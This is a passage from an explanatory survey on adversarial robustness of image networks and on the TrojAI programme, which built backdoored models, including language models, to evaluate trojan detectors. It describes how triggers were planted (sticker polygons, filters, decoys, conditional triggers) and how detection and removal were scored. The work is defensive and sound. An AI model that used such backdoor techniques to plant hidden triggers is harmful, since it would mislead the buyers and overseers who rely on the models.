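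In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) argued that claims of greater robustness for transformers rested on unfair comparisons. A typical one compared ResNet-50, with about 25 million weights, to a transformer with 86 million. The networks also differed in training data, number of epochs and augmentation. Bai and colleagues instead trained ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a transformer with about 22 million weights, on ImageNet for 100 epochs, and the two reached almost the same accuracy (76.9% and 76.8%). Without a defence, DeiT-S was slightly more robust under AutoAttack at the tiny limit of 0.001, scoring 22.1% against 17.8% for ResNet-50. At the usual limit of 4/255, both scored zero.

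After adversarial training, DeiT-S scored 40.3% under PGD with 100 steps and ResNet-50 scored 32.3%. The team then replaced ResNet-50's usual activation function, ReLU, with GELU, which transformers normally use. ReLU is max(0, x) and has a sharp corner at zero, which earlier work had suggested weakens adversarial training. GELU is a smooth curve of similar shape. With GELU, ResNet-50 rose to 40.3% under PGD and from 26.4% to 35.5% under AutoAttack, matching DeiT-S on both attacks.

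Bai and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks can match transformers by adopting transformer training recipes. The convolutional recipe uses the SGD optimiser and little augmentation, and the transformer recipe uses the AdamW optimiser and strong augmentation. The paper also counts the activation function as part of the recipe, but it is arguably part of the network, and the rest of the transformer recipe did not help ResNet-50. The table gives robust accuracy under PGD at 4/255.

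| Network | Convolutional recipe | Transformer recipe |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | 32.3% | Optimiser made training collapse; augmentation made it unstable |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | 40.3% | Not reported |
| DeiT-S (with GELU) | 31.9% | 40.3% |

DeiT-S also needed a change to its own training recipe. Training on attacked images with strong augmentation gave it only about 4% robust accuracy under a short PGD attack. Phasing in the augmentation over the first ten epochs raised this to about 44%.

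The result depends on which cells of the table are compared. The transformer is eight points ahead if each network has its usual activation function and recipe, and level if ResNet-50 switches to GELU. It is eight points behind if both use GELU and the convolutional recipe. For choosing a network to deploy, the relevant comparison is between each architecture at its best, which here is a tie. Working out what attention (the patch-comparing step) contributes requires the whole table, including the missing cell.

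For one other attack, which covers up to a tenth of the image with textured patches, the training recipe explained the whole gap. The undefended DeiT-S scored 47.7% and ResNet-50 scored 19.7%. Adding CutMix, which pastes pieces of one training image into another, raised ResNet-50's score to 49.1%. None of the recipes the team tried closed the gap on ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult natural photographs. DeiT-S scored 12.2% on it, and ResNet-50 scored 6.3% with the best recipe the team found.

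### A larger comparison with a different verdict

In *RobustART*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) trained 49 well-known architectures on ImageNet for 100 epochs with the same augmentation and learning-rate schedule. They also tested 1,200 networks from an architecture search. The training settings differed only in the optimiser. Convolutional networks used SGD and the others used AdamW, because transformers often fail to train with SGD. After running nine attacks at three limits each, they concluded that transformers resist adversarial examples better than convolutional networks do.

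This conflicts with the earlier tie less than it seems to, because that tie was between adversarially trained networks, while RobustART mainly compares undefended ones. It ranks them at the smallest limits, such as 0.5/255, and Bai and colleagues also found the undefended transformer slightly ahead at a tiny limit. But the transformers' lead can reverse at larger limits. Under PGD, DeiT models beat ResNeXt, a relative of ResNet, at 0.5/255 and lost to it at 2/255. The transformer ViT-B/16 withstood every attack on 22.3% of images at the smallest limits and on less than 0.1% at the middle ones.

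These scores appear to count only images that the network classifies correctly without an attack, since one adversarially trained ViT-B/16 scores 75.8% although its ordinary accuracy is 74.7%. This inflates the scores of less accurate networks the most. As a share of all images, the undefended ViT-B/16's score falls from 22.3% to about 14.8%, which is still higher than WideResNet-101-2's score of at most 9.6%.

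The shared recipe lowered the transformers' scores. ViT-B/16 reached 66.7% ordinary accuracy with it and 75.1% with a recipe designed for transformers. Tang and colleagues also concluded that convolutional networks handle image corruptions better than transformers, but this result seems to depend on the recipe. On their corruption test, ViT-B/16 scored 30.0 with the shared recipe and 41.5 with the transformer recipe, while ResNet-50 scored 41.4 with the shared recipe. Switching to AdamW also raised the PGD score of MobileNetV3, a small convolutional network for phones, from 11.4% to 21.6%, but made ResNets less robust in most tests.

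Oddly, larger networks in the EfficientNet family were easier to fool. But larger EfficientNets also take larger images, from 224 pixels across for the smallest to 260 for the third smallest. Among the searched networks, Tang and colleagues sampled some that differed only in image size and found that larger images made them less robust. The EfficientNet result may therefore be due to image size rather than network size.

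Later papers have not shown that one architecture is clearly more robust. According to a summary in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026), transformers are not inherently more robust, but some training methods can make them more robust.

### Varying architecture and recipe together

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) varied both architecture and training recipe. It adapted 40 pre-trained networks, covering 19 architectures with 5 to 90 million weights, to each of six small image datasets. It used two kinds of adversarial training and three schedules, which makes 40 × 2 × 3 × 6 = 1,440 combinations. The researchers tuned the settings of each combination separately, so no architecture had to use a recipe tuned for another.

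One kind of adversarial training simply teaches the network the correct labels of attacked images. The other, called TRADES, minimises

ℓ(f(x), y) + β · KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′))

where x is an ordinary image, y its label and x′ the attacked version. The left-hand term rewards correct answers on ordinary images. KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, so the right-hand term penalises the network if the attack changes its output. The weight β sets the balance.

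ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, trained with TRADES was the best combination overall. A convolutional network also came first on each of the six datasets. TRADES helped convolutional networks and hybrids of convolutional networks and transformers, but on average it made little difference to transformers. A study that used only the simpler training method would therefore have underestimated convolutional networks.

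The training schedule also changed the ranking. Networks with adversarial pre-training took the top three places when the researchers trained for only five epochs, and again when they trained only the last layer. When they trained the whole network for 50 epochs, the best of these networks came ninth.

This design still doesn't fully separate architecture from training, because the pre-trained networks already existed and differ in both, as in a gathered collection. Only five had adversarial pre-training, and none of those was small. Each combination had a fixed computing budget for tuning, so slower networks got fewer attempts.

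### How much the seed changes

Networks with the same architecture, dataset and recipe still differ if their random seeds differ. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) trained ten small ResNets on MNIST, changing only the seed. It measured each network's certified robustness, the share of 100 test images for which a program could prove that no allowed change to the image would alter the network's answer.

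| Limit | Average certified robustness | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

The standard deviation in ordinary accuracy was only 0.057 points. The choice of images doesn't explain the spread in certified robustness, because networks that did well on one half of the 100 images also did well on the other, with correlations of at least 0.966. On a second dataset, photographs of Mars labelled for frost, the standard deviation across seeds ranged from 4.9 to 11.8 points. Le and Cao point out that 11 papers on certified robustness reported improvements of at most 9.85 points, and none gave a confidence interval.

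The MNIST networks differ less than the figures suggest. Average certified robustness falls by about 30 points for each 0.001 added to the limit, so a standard deviation of 28.9 points corresponds to a difference of roughly 0.001, or 14%, in the size of change the networks can withstand. The networks had no adversarial training, so the spread may be different for the defended networks in the 11 papers. The researchers also stopped each training run at a set accuracy, so the number of epochs may have varied along with the seed.

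Adversarially trained networks can be much more stable across random seeds. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports robust accuracy for four training methods, each run with three seeds, and the standard deviations were between 0.2 and 0.7 points.

The number of seeds a study needs depends on which of these cases it resembles. If results vary between seeds with standard deviation s, the difference between two methods with k seeds each has a standard error of s√(2/k). Reducing this to one point takes 2s² seeds per method, which is one seed if s is 0.7 points and about 280 if s is 11.8. Even a small s matters when architectures are nearly tied. If s were 0.5 points for the adversarially trained NAS-Bench-201 networks, the average of three seeds would have a standard error of about 0.3 points, too large to identify the best of several architectures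 that differ by a few tenths of a point.

### The price of control

Training thousands of networks is practical only if they are small. The NAS-Bench-201 collections use images 16 or 32 pixels across and architectures that differ in just six connections. On CIFAR-10, the best adversarially trained architecture reaches 79.4% accuracy without an attack and 48.2% under PGD. Both figures are well below those of RobustBench's leader, although the leader was tested with AutoAttack, which is harder to withstand. A pattern that holds across all 6,466 architectures may not hold for networks like that leader.

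A single recipe can also favour one architecture, as the usual recipe on RobustBench favours WideResNets. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) trains every network with the 300-epoch recipe designed for DeiT, so that only the architecture can explain any differences. DeiT-S performed better on unfamiliar images than the ResNets, some of which had modified building blocks. But a recipe that suits DeiT-S may leave a ResNet poorly trained, like the undertrained target models in security papers.

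Testing fewer architectures would free up computing time for more recipes. Wu, Liu and colleagues trained 19,398 networks per dataset, with one recipe and three seeds. With similar computing time per network, they could have trained 323 architectures with 20 recipes and three seeds each, for a total of 19,380 networks. That would cover only a twentieth of the architectures, but it would show which ones still rank highest when the recipe changes.

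## TrojAI: 19,264 models built to test backdoor detectors

Anyone can download the NAS-Bench-201 networks with all their results and tune a method to them. TrojAI also built its models to a plan, but it kept secret which of its test models had backdoors. The programme started in 2020 with money from IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Contracted research teams wrote the detectors, while evaluators at NIST, the US standards institute, and at partner laboratories built the models and ran the tests.

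### A buyer with a finished model

The TrojAI programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes the threat from a buyer's point of view. An organisation hires a contractor to train a model, or downloads one, and receives a network without a reliable record of its training data. It must then decide whether the network contains a backdoor, which the programme calls a trojan, but measuring ordinary accuracy won't reveal one.

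This situation rules out many defences. The buyer can't search the training data for poisoned examples, and has no images with the trigger, so STRIP and NEO would have nothing to detect. TrojAI also excluded backdoors built into a network's architecture, because a buyer can find those by comparing the network with the published design. The buyer therefore has only the weights and, usually, a few ordinary inputs to work with.

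### What the evaluators built

The evaluators built 19,264 models in 27 datasets, and roughly half of the models contain a backdoor.

| Kind of model | Models | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Text models for a single task, such as judging reviews | 6,882 | 1,088 GB |
| Image classifiers | 6,790 | 1,042 GB |
| Cybersecurity models, such as malware detectors | 2,568 | 44 GB |
| Agents that navigate simulated worlds | 1,912 | 61 GB |
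| Object detectors | 918 | 208 GB |
| Large language models | 194 | 815 GB |

The smallest networks have only a few layers and the largest have 9 billion weights. Language models make up 1% of the collection but take up a quarter of its storage.

Triggers vary by type of model. In one object-detection example, a patch on a single zebra makes the network miss that zebra but still detect the rest of the herd. One set of agents learned to cross a grid while avoiding lava, but the backdoored agents walked into the lava when five squares of it formed a cross.

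The evaluators trained each model from scratch with its own random seed where they could. For object detectors and large language models, they started from public pre-trained networks. This made some backdoor detection much easier, because a backdoor detector can subtract the public network's weights from the suspect model's and look for anything odd in the small difference. Starting from a public network is still realistic, since an attacker could well download a popular model, add a backdoor and upload it under a similar name.

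Another 28,235 models were left out of the rounds, including 15,464 from a single round in March 2021. Some were spares and others were not accurate enough. According to the Department of Commerce's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* page, some also had triggers that did not work reliably enough. The released backdoors are therefore strong ones, and a detector's error rate on them may not apply to weaker backdoors. An attacker might accept a weaker backdoor if the trigger needs to work only once in several attempts.

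### One image round from start to finish

In the first round, the evaluators varied the architecture, the size of the trigger and the share of poisoned training images. According to NIST's *image-classification-jun2020*, none of these was strongly related to how hard a backdoor was to detect. The second round, documented in NIST's *image-classification-aug2020*, varied the number of classes (around 10 or around 20), the type of trigger, and whether the trigger affected one class, two classes or all of them.

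The images showed invented traffic signs pasted onto photographs of real roads. A program rotated and resized the signs, and added noise and sometimes rain or fog. Each model learned to recognise between 5 and 25 signs. The models used more than 20 architectures, from small networks for phones to a ResNet with 152 layers.

Half of the models received one of two types of trigger, either a polygon with 3 to 12 sides, placed on the sign like a sticker, or an Instagram-style colour filter over the whole image. Filters are a difficult case for Neural Cleanse, which searches for small triggers. The evaluators also varied the polygon's colour, the trigger's size (2% to 25% of the image area) and the share of poisoned images in the target class (1% to 50%), and recorded all of these settings.

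When a trigger was meant to affect only one class, the evaluators often added decoys to the training data, which are images of other classes with the same trigger and their correct labels. Suppose a red triangle should make a network read stop signs as speed limits. If the training images show the triangle only on stop signs labelled "speed limit", the network may learn that the triangle itself means "speed limit" and misread every sign that carries it. With decoys, the network has to learn that the triangle matters only on a stop sign. Neural Cleanse, which looks for a pattern that works on every sign, may miss a backdoor limited to stop signs.

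In round 4, a model could have several triggers at once, with conditions on when they worked (TrojAI, 2020, *Round4 Is Now Live*). A polygon might work as a trigger only if it was red, or only in the bottom left of the sign.

A model had to classify more than 99% of ordinary images correctly to enter the round. Reese and colleagues estimate that a simple image model takes 5 to 10 hours to train on a fast GPU. At that rate, training the 1,392 models in round 2 would have taken one GPU about 10 to 19 months.

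The evaluators published 1,104 of these models with their labels so teams could develop detectors. They kept 144 for the test and another 144, the holdout set, for a later check. The same process generated all three sets, and NIST warns on its *Results* page that the scores do not indicate a detector's general quality.

### Detectors in a sealed machine

To enter, a team packed its detector and all the software it needed into one file and shared it with NIST. A server copied the file to a virtual machine, cut the machine off from the network and ran the detector on the hidden models. For each model, the detector had to return the probability of a backdoor. Teams could submit roughly every 12 hours.

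The teams did not receive the test models. Sending them would have been simpler, but someone could then have studied difficult models by hand, and the programme was meant to produce automatic tools.

The server also gave Round 2 submissions a 24-hour time limit (Kulp-McDowall, 2020, *Round 3 is Now Live!*), which allowed ten minutes for each of the 144 models. At the speed Zhang and colleagues measured, Neural Cleanse would not have finished.

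Hidden test models don't fully prevent tuning, because a team can repeatedly submit variations and keep whatever raises its score. The holdout set is a check on this. In round 1, five submissions from four teams met the target on the test models and went on to the holdout models, where only three met it again. That could be a sign of tuning, but each set had only 100 models, and the target was still within the margins of error of the two that fell short.

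### Why AUC replaced cross-entropy

The target in those early rounds used cross-entropy. If a detector gives a model probability p of containing a backdoor, and y is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one, the loss is

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

and the detector's score is the average over all models, with lower scores being better. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores log 2, or about 0.69. Teams had to get below half of that, 0.3465.

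Cross-entropy punishes confident mistakes severely. An answer of 0.9 for a clean model costs 2.3, an answer of 0.99 costs 4.6, and an answer of 1 costs infinitely much. Suppose a detector judges 90 of 100 models correctly and always answers either 0.99 or 0.01. Its score is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 4.61 = 0.47

and it misses the target. If its makers replace those answers with 0.9 and 0.1, the score becomes

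0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.33

and it passes, although it has not changed its mind about a single model. Reese and colleagues say that teams soon learned to clip their answers in this way and spent a lot of time adjusting probabilities. The two submissions that missed the round 1 target on the holdout set show the same problem. Both had an AUC of about 0.89, according to TrojAI (2020), in *TrojAI Round 1 Completion*, so they were good at ranking backdoored models above clean ones.

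The programme later made AUC its main measure. AUC depends only on the order in which a detector ranks the models, so if the errors in the example above are spread evenly between clean and backdoored models, the AUC is 0.90 with or without clipping. However, a buyer with one model has nothing to rank it against. The buyer needs a threshold above which to reject a model and needs to know how often clean models exceed it, and even a high AUC does not provide this information.

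### Scoring the removal of a backdoor

From 2022 the programme also asked teams to remove backdoors. A method can remove any backdoor by ruining the network, so the score, called fidelity, multiplies the reduction in attack success rate (ASR) by the share of accuracy that survives:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before

If treatment cuts a trigger's success rate from 95% of images to 19%, and ordinary accuracy falls from 90% to 81%, the proportional reduction in trigger success is 0.8 and the share of accuracy kept is 0.9. Fidelity is the product of the two, 0.72.

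For language models, the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, replaces accuracy. One entry in the October 2024 round lowered the average MMLU score to 23%, about what guessing would give, and had a fidelity of 0.22.

Fidelity scores need a baseline, however. A clean model has no backdoor to remove, so the programme sets the left-hand factor to 1, and a method that leaves the model unchanged scores 1 on it. The averages on the October 2024 leaderboard imply that 12 of the 21 hidden models had backdoors. Leaving all 21 models unchanged would therefore have scored 9/21, or 0.43. The best entry on the leaderboard that Reese and colleagues reproduce scored 0.52, and the triggers still worked 66% of the time after its treatment.

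### What counts as a clean model

In TrojAI, a model is clean if nobody planted a trigger in it. A detector can use only the model's behaviour and weights, not its history, to determine this. A poorly trained network may regularly confuse two similar signs, so that a small mark on one is enough to make the network classify it as the other. Even an accurate network has adversarial examples, and a patch that an attacker designs after training can look much like a trigger planted during training.

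In October 2020, Kulp-McDowall told participants that concerns about false positives in the round 2 data were one reason for moving on to round 3. The evaluators tried to widen the gap between clean and backdoored models by requiring high accuracy and adding adversarial training. In round 3 they attacked 10% or 30% of the training batches, with perturbation limits of 4/255, 8/255 or 16/255, according to NIST's *image-classification-dec2020*.

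A software bug in round 1 mislabelled four training models and two test models as "poisoned" when they contained no trigger. A perfect detector would therefore have appeared to miss two of the 50 test models labelled "poisoned".

The fifth round, in March 2021, had a more serious fault. Its test set consisted of 504 networks that classified reviews as positive or negative, and half of them were supposed to be clean. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2021) lists 47 corrupted models and explains that a packaging error left triggers in nominally clean ones. If all 47 were among the 252 "clean" test models, a perfect detector would have had an apparent false positive rate of 19%. Its AUC could not have exceeded about 0.91 unless it could distinguish the mislabelled models from the other backdoored ones. If it had assigned a probability of 0.99 to backdoored models and 0.01 to clean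 ones, its cross-entropy would have been 0.44, too high to meet the early rounds' target.

NIST advises researchers to ignore that round and use the next one, which opened on 22 March 2021. A bug in the dataset took it offline about three hours later, and it reopened after two days with new models (TrojAI, 2021, *Round6 Is Now Live*).

### Clean models that several detectors flagged

Different teams' detectors sometimes raised false alarms on the same models. The evaluators took each team's best detector in each of the first 12 rounds and listed the clean test models that at least half of the teams got wrong. The lists contain 126 of 1,730 clean models, or 7%. If six detectors each had a false positive rate of 10% and made their mistakes independently, at least three would wrongly flag a given clean model about 1.6% of the time. The higher observed rate suggests that something about the models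 misleads detectors.

Reese and colleagues call these models candidates for natural vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that nobody planted but that an attacker could use like a backdoor. To find out what the candidates had in common, the evaluators looked at each setting, such as the strength of adversarial training, and drew 10,000 random groups of clean models, each group as large as the set of candidates. They then checked whether the candidates were more unusual than 95% of these groups.

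In round 4, only the strength of adversarial training stood out. This is weak evidence on its own, because there were only six candidates and about one in 20 settings tested at the 95% level should stand out by chance. But the same setting stood out again in round 5, and across the rounds candidates tended to have had more adversarial training than other clean models. This is awkward because the evaluators had introduced adversarial training to make clean models easier to tell from backdoored ones. The result doesn't establish a cause, and detectors correctly judged many clean models with equally strong adversarial training.

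The candidates also sometimes shared a dataset. In round 5, half of them were trained on the same set of grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets in the round. In rounds 6 and 9, one dataset was similarly overrepresented among the candidates. Perhaps some datasets produce fragile models, or perhaps detectors work poorly on models trained on unusual text.

Round 5, the March 2021 round with the 47 corrupted test models, may have a simpler explanation. It had 36 candidates, more than any other round. The study counts 252 clean models there, so it seems to have kept the corrupted ones. If the detectors ran on the corrupted versions, many of the 36 "false alarms" may have been correct, and the shared dataset may reflect the packaging error more than natural vulnerabilities. Comparing the two lists of models would settle this.

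### Searching clean models for triggers

The evaluators also attacked the models directly, using round 11, the last round to use traffic signs. For each model, they computed a patch to make it misread signs as consistently as possible. They tried three patch sizes, either on the sign or in the background, and repeated each attack from five random starting points. The smallest patches on the sign covered 5% to 15% of it, the same range as the planted polygons.

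Large patches fooled both clean and backdoored networks, probably because they become the main sign in the picture. Small patches on the sign succeeded more than 80% of the time only on some of the backdoored networks, where the search had often rediscovered the planted trigger. When the attacked class had a planted trigger, 73% of these successful patches caused the same misclassification as that trigger, and most of them looked similar to it. Without the patches that overlapped with planted triggers, the results for clean and backdoored networks were similar.

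The patch's content also mattered. The evaluators replaced the computed patches with plain black, random noise or a picture of an unfamiliar sign. All three did worse, and the black and noise patches had no effect when placed in the background.

Reese and colleagues conclude that natural vulnerabilities exist but are weaker than planted triggers, which work almost every time. They think the labels "clean" and "poisoned" still distinguish two kinds of model, and natural vulnerabilities do not appear to have distorted the programme's scores.

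Only one of Round 11's 108 clean models was a candidate, so the patch attacks could hardly show whether vulnerable models tend to trigger false alarms. Round 1 would have been a better choice for testing the part about scores, because 14% of its clean models were candidates.

The labels are sound for judging whether somebody tampered with a model, but a buyer may care more about whether the model can be fooled. Reese and colleagues describe a network that labels buildings in aerial photographs and has learned to associate football pitches with schools. An army that knew this could build a pitch on its base so that the network would label the base a school. Nobody planted a backdoor in that network, so TrojAI would count a detector's warning as a false alarm, but the buyer would probably be glad of it.

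### When backdoors are rare

TrojAI's even split between clean and backdoored models is a sensible design, since it measures misses and false alarms about equally well. But it makes alarms look more trustworthy than they would be for a buyer. Let a detector catch a share s of backdoored models and falsely flag a share f of clean ones, and let q be the share of all models that have a backdoor. The share of its alarms that are correct is

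sq / (sq + f(1 − q))

For a detector that catches 90% of backdoored models and falsely flags 10% of clean ones, checking 10,000 models gives these results.

| Share of models with a backdoor | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
| 10% | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 999 | 0.9% |

The detector's AUC is the same in every row, because it doesn't depend on how common backdoors are. Nobody knows what share of the models that companies buy or download have backdoors, but it is surely far below half.

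Such a detector would still be useful for screening. If 1 in 100 models has a backdoor, it would narrow 10,000 models down to 1,080, including 90 of the 100 with backdoors. But it would usually be unfair to reject a supplier because of a single alarm.

The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.9% for half of the alarms to be correct at that prevalence. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence takes about 330 clean models with no false alarms. Round 2's test and holdout sets together have 144 clean models.

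## What TrojAI's detectors had learned

TrojAI's evaluators usually made a round's hidden test models the same way as the models they published for training. A detector could do well by learning something specific to how that round's models were made. The evaluators kept the submitted detectors, so they could later run some of them on other models and look for patterns in the detectors' mistakes.

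### Two ways to look for a backdoor

Reese and colleagues sort most of the programme's detectors into two families.

**Weight analysis** looks for signs of a backdoor in a suspect model's weights, without running the model. A team takes many labelled models, computes numbers from their weights, such as each layer's average and largest weight, and trains a classifier to tell the clean models from the backdoored ones. One team's version checked a whole set of malware detectors in about ten minutes, with an AUC of 0.99.

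**Trigger inversion**, the method Neural Cleanse uses, runs the model and searches for a small change to the input that makes the model give the attacker's answer. The search is slow, so several teams worked on speeding it up. K-Arm, from a team at Purdue University, tries one class at a time and favours classes whose candidate triggers are small or shrinking quickly. It sometimes picks other classes at random, in case the right class's trigger shrinks slowly at first. K-Arm took 62% to 99% less time than Neural Cleanse and another older scanner.

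Text needs a different kind of search, because a program can't change a word by 1% the way it can change a pixel. PICCOLO, also from Purdue, represents an unknown trigger word as a mixture of the whole vocabulary, such as 60% "cat" and 40% "tractor", and adjusts the percentages to make the model misclassify more often. It reached an AUC of around 0.9 on models from three TrojAI text rounds and two other attacks.

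Neither family was better in every round. The table compares trigger inversion with a simple form of weight analysis from *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024).

| Round | AUC of weight analysis | AUC of the best trigger inversion method listed |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Traffic signs, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
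| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.52 | 0.93 |

The first of the two object-detection rounds, in August 2022, used two architectures and one dataset, which Reese and colleagues say favoured classifiers trained on labelled models. The second, in February 2023, used more architectures and datasets, and its test models had different triggers from its training models. Weight analysis did no better than guessing in that round.

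Weight analysis also tended to do worse on larger networks. One explanation is that a large network can spread a backdoor over many tiny changes to its weights, while a small one needs bigger changes that are easier to spot. Larger networks also give the classifier more numbers to learn from, so it needs more labelled models to avoid learning noise.

### Detectors tried on other rounds

The evaluators ran detectors submitted to image rounds 2, 3 and 4 (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) on the models from all three rounds.

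Most detectors did best on the round they were built for. One team's round 3 detectors did well on that round but poorly on rounds 2 and 4, and another team's round 4 detectors did well on that round but not on rounds 2 and 3. The Purdue team, working with Rutgers University and the company Perspecta, built some round 4 detectors that also did well on round 2 and reasonably well on round 3. Reese and colleagues count this as a success because one of the programme's goals was to produce detectors that work on many kinds of model.

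However, it is easier for a detector to work on earlier rounds than on later ones. The training models from rounds 2 and 3 were already public when teams built their round 4 detectors, so a team could have used them. A buyer needs a detector that works on models made after the detector was built. None of the Purdue team's round 3 detectors worked well on round 4, and its round 2 detectors did only slightly better than guessing on round 3 and poorly on round 4.

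The comparison used cross-entropy instead of AUC, so some detectors that seemed to fail on another round may still have ranked that round's backdoored models above its clean ones.

The evaluators also compared scores on round 4's training, test and holdout models. Three early submissions from the Purdue team did very well on the training models and poorly on the other two sets, a typical sign of overfitting. The next submission did worse on the training models but better on the others, and it met the round's target. Scores were not noticeably better on the test models than on the holdout models, which suggests that teams had not tuned their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions.

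### Which models the detectors misjudged

To find out what makes a model hard to judge, the evaluators trained a decision tree for each of the better detectors to predict whether that detector would judge a model correctly. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, here about a model's recorded properties, such as whether it trained for fewer than four epochs. The evaluators then used Shapley values to measure how much each property contributed to the tree's predictions.

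A Shapley value is the average change in a prediction when one property becomes known, across every order in which the properties could become known. Suppose a tree predicts that a detector has an 80% chance of being right about a model when none of the model's properties are known. The chance becomes 90% given the number of epochs, 84% given the learning rate and 92% given both. The number of epochs adds 10 percentage points if it becomes known first and 8 if it becomes known second, so its Shapley value is 9 points. The value for the learning rate is 3 points, and the two add up to the total rise of 12.

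The evaluators averaged the absolute values over all models, so the result shows the size of a property's effect but not its direction, which they had to work out separately.

In the February 2021 round, the predicted accuracy shifted by an average of only 0.5 percentage points with architecture and 0.9 with the background photographs, but by more than 4 with the number of epochs. Architecture also had little effect in September 2022 when averaged over six teams, but some teams' detectors depended on it heavily.

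| Team, September 2022 | MobileNet v2 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspecta-IUB | 67.2% | 95.1% | 77.4% |
| ICSI-2 | 76.5% | 87.8% | 83.1% |
| TrinitySRITrojAI | 83.8% | 83.3% | 75.7% |

The table shows how often each team's detectors were right. The average across the three teams is 76% for MobileNet and 89% for ResNet-50, but the gap between the two was 28 points for the first team and zero for the third.

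The type of detector may explain why architecture mattered so little in the February 2021 round. Both teams in that analysis had strong trigger inversion methods in that round, which work through the model's inputs and outputs. A weight-analysis classifier has to learn what normal weights look like for each architecture, so its accuracy is more likely to vary between them.

The largest effect in August 2022 came from training time. Detectors were right about 94% of models trained for fewer than four epochs and 75% of the rest. (Confusingly, the same analysis also lists the number of training epochs among the properties that made no difference.)

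### How many models are behind the percentages?

The published margins of error for those two figures are 0.7 and 1.2 percentage points. They come from treating 10,077 verdicts as independent, but 70 detectors produced those verdicts on the same 144 models. Some of the detectors were successive versions from one team, so they probably made many of the same mistakes.

In the worst case, all 70 detectors would agree about every model, so the sample size would be only the number of models, which is 66 for the 94% figure and 78 for the 75% figure. The margins of error would then be about 6 and 10 points, and the gap of almost 20 points would still be too large to attribute to chance.

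Other results from the round are less certain. Detectors correctly classified 68% of the models with the lowest learning rates and 85% of the others. The published margin of error for the 68% is 2.7 points, but that result is based on only 16 models. In the worst case the margin is about 23 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

The trees themselves may also be less reliable than they look. Most reproduced their detector's results with an F1 score of at least 95% (F1 is a measure of accuracy that balances misses against false alarms). But the evaluators let the trees grow to any depth, and they appear to have scored them on data that included the models used to train them. A deep tree can memorise its training models. If it memorised four-fifths of the models and was right about 75% of the rest, its overall accuracy would be

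0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 75% = 95%

A score on unseen models alone would show how well the tree imitates the detector.

### Conclusions that reversed

Several properties that made models harder to judge in one round made them easier to judge in another. The table gives the share of verdicts that were correct for models with low and high values of each property.

| Property | Round | Low values | High values |
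|---|---|---|---|
| Training epochs | Object detection, August 2022 | 94.1% (under 4) | 74.5% (4 or more) |
| Training epochs | Text, January 2022 | 83.6% (under 26) | 97.3% (26 or more) |
| Precision on clean images | Object detection, August 2022 | 78.8% (under 0.30) | 86.5% (0.30 or more) |
| Precision on clean images | Object detection, February 2023 | 90.4% (under 0.66) | 78.8% (0.66 or more) |
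| Batch size | Object detection, August 2022 | 92.1% (up to 4) | 81.0% (over 4) |
| Batch size | Question answering, August 2023 | 80.8% (under 24) | 84.8% (24 or more) |

Some of these reversals may not be real. The 97.3% for long training in January 2022 comes from only 75 verdicts, made by 25 detectors on three models. The cut-offs between high and low also differ between rounds. A model trained for ten epochs counts as high in August 2022 and low in January 2022, so both results would fit if models with a middling number of epochs were the hardest to judge. Reese and colleagues suggest that the reversal for precision arose because one round measured it on validation images and the other on test images.

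Another problem is that the evaluators did not choose all of these properties. They could set the learning rate, but the number of epochs and the final accuracy depended partly on how training went. The effect of anything that slowed training could therefore be mistaken for an effect of training time. In August 2022, for example, detectors correctly classified 95% of the models trained without artificial colour distortion and 79% of those trained with it. If distorted images take longer to learn, this result and the one for epochs may largely describe the same models.

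The backdoor itself may be a confounder. If clean models finish training sooner and are also easier to judge, short training will seem to help the detectors. The published figures imply that detectors in that round were right about roughly 87% of clean models and 80% of backdoored ones. That 7-point difference can't fully explain a gap of almost 20 points.

The apparent effect of fog and rain in the traffic-sign images reversed after the evaluators controlled the amount of each. In February 2021, before they did so, models with little of either seemed harder to judge. In September 2022, models with more fog and rain were slightly harder to judge.

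Even within one round, the direction of an effect could be unclear. The discussion of the February 2021 results says that backdoors were harder to detect when the trigger appeared in a larger share of the training data, but the summary of the same results says the opposite.

A separate analysis, using software that searches data for possible causes, linked adversarial training to the performance of the best detector in both February 2021 and April 2021. In the decision trees for April 2021, however, the method of adversarial training made almost no difference. Both findings could be correct, because the two analyses used different sets of detectors and the causal search covered only backdoored models.

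### Three hundred models out of 900 million

The evaluators estimate that the settings they could control in the February 2021 round allow about 900 million different models. They analysed about 300, or 0.00003%. Each model takes 5 to 10 hours to train, so a single GPU would need at least half a million years to train them all.

A sample that covers little of the space can still give a reliable average effect, just as an opinion poll can work with a tiny share of the population. Finding out how settings combine is harder. A space of 900 million models is about as large as one with 30 settings of two values each (2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion). In a balanced sample of 300 models, each value of a setting would appear in 150 of them. But three settings have eight combinations, with about 38 models each. Five settings have 32 combinations, with about nine models each, and eight have 256, with about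 one each.

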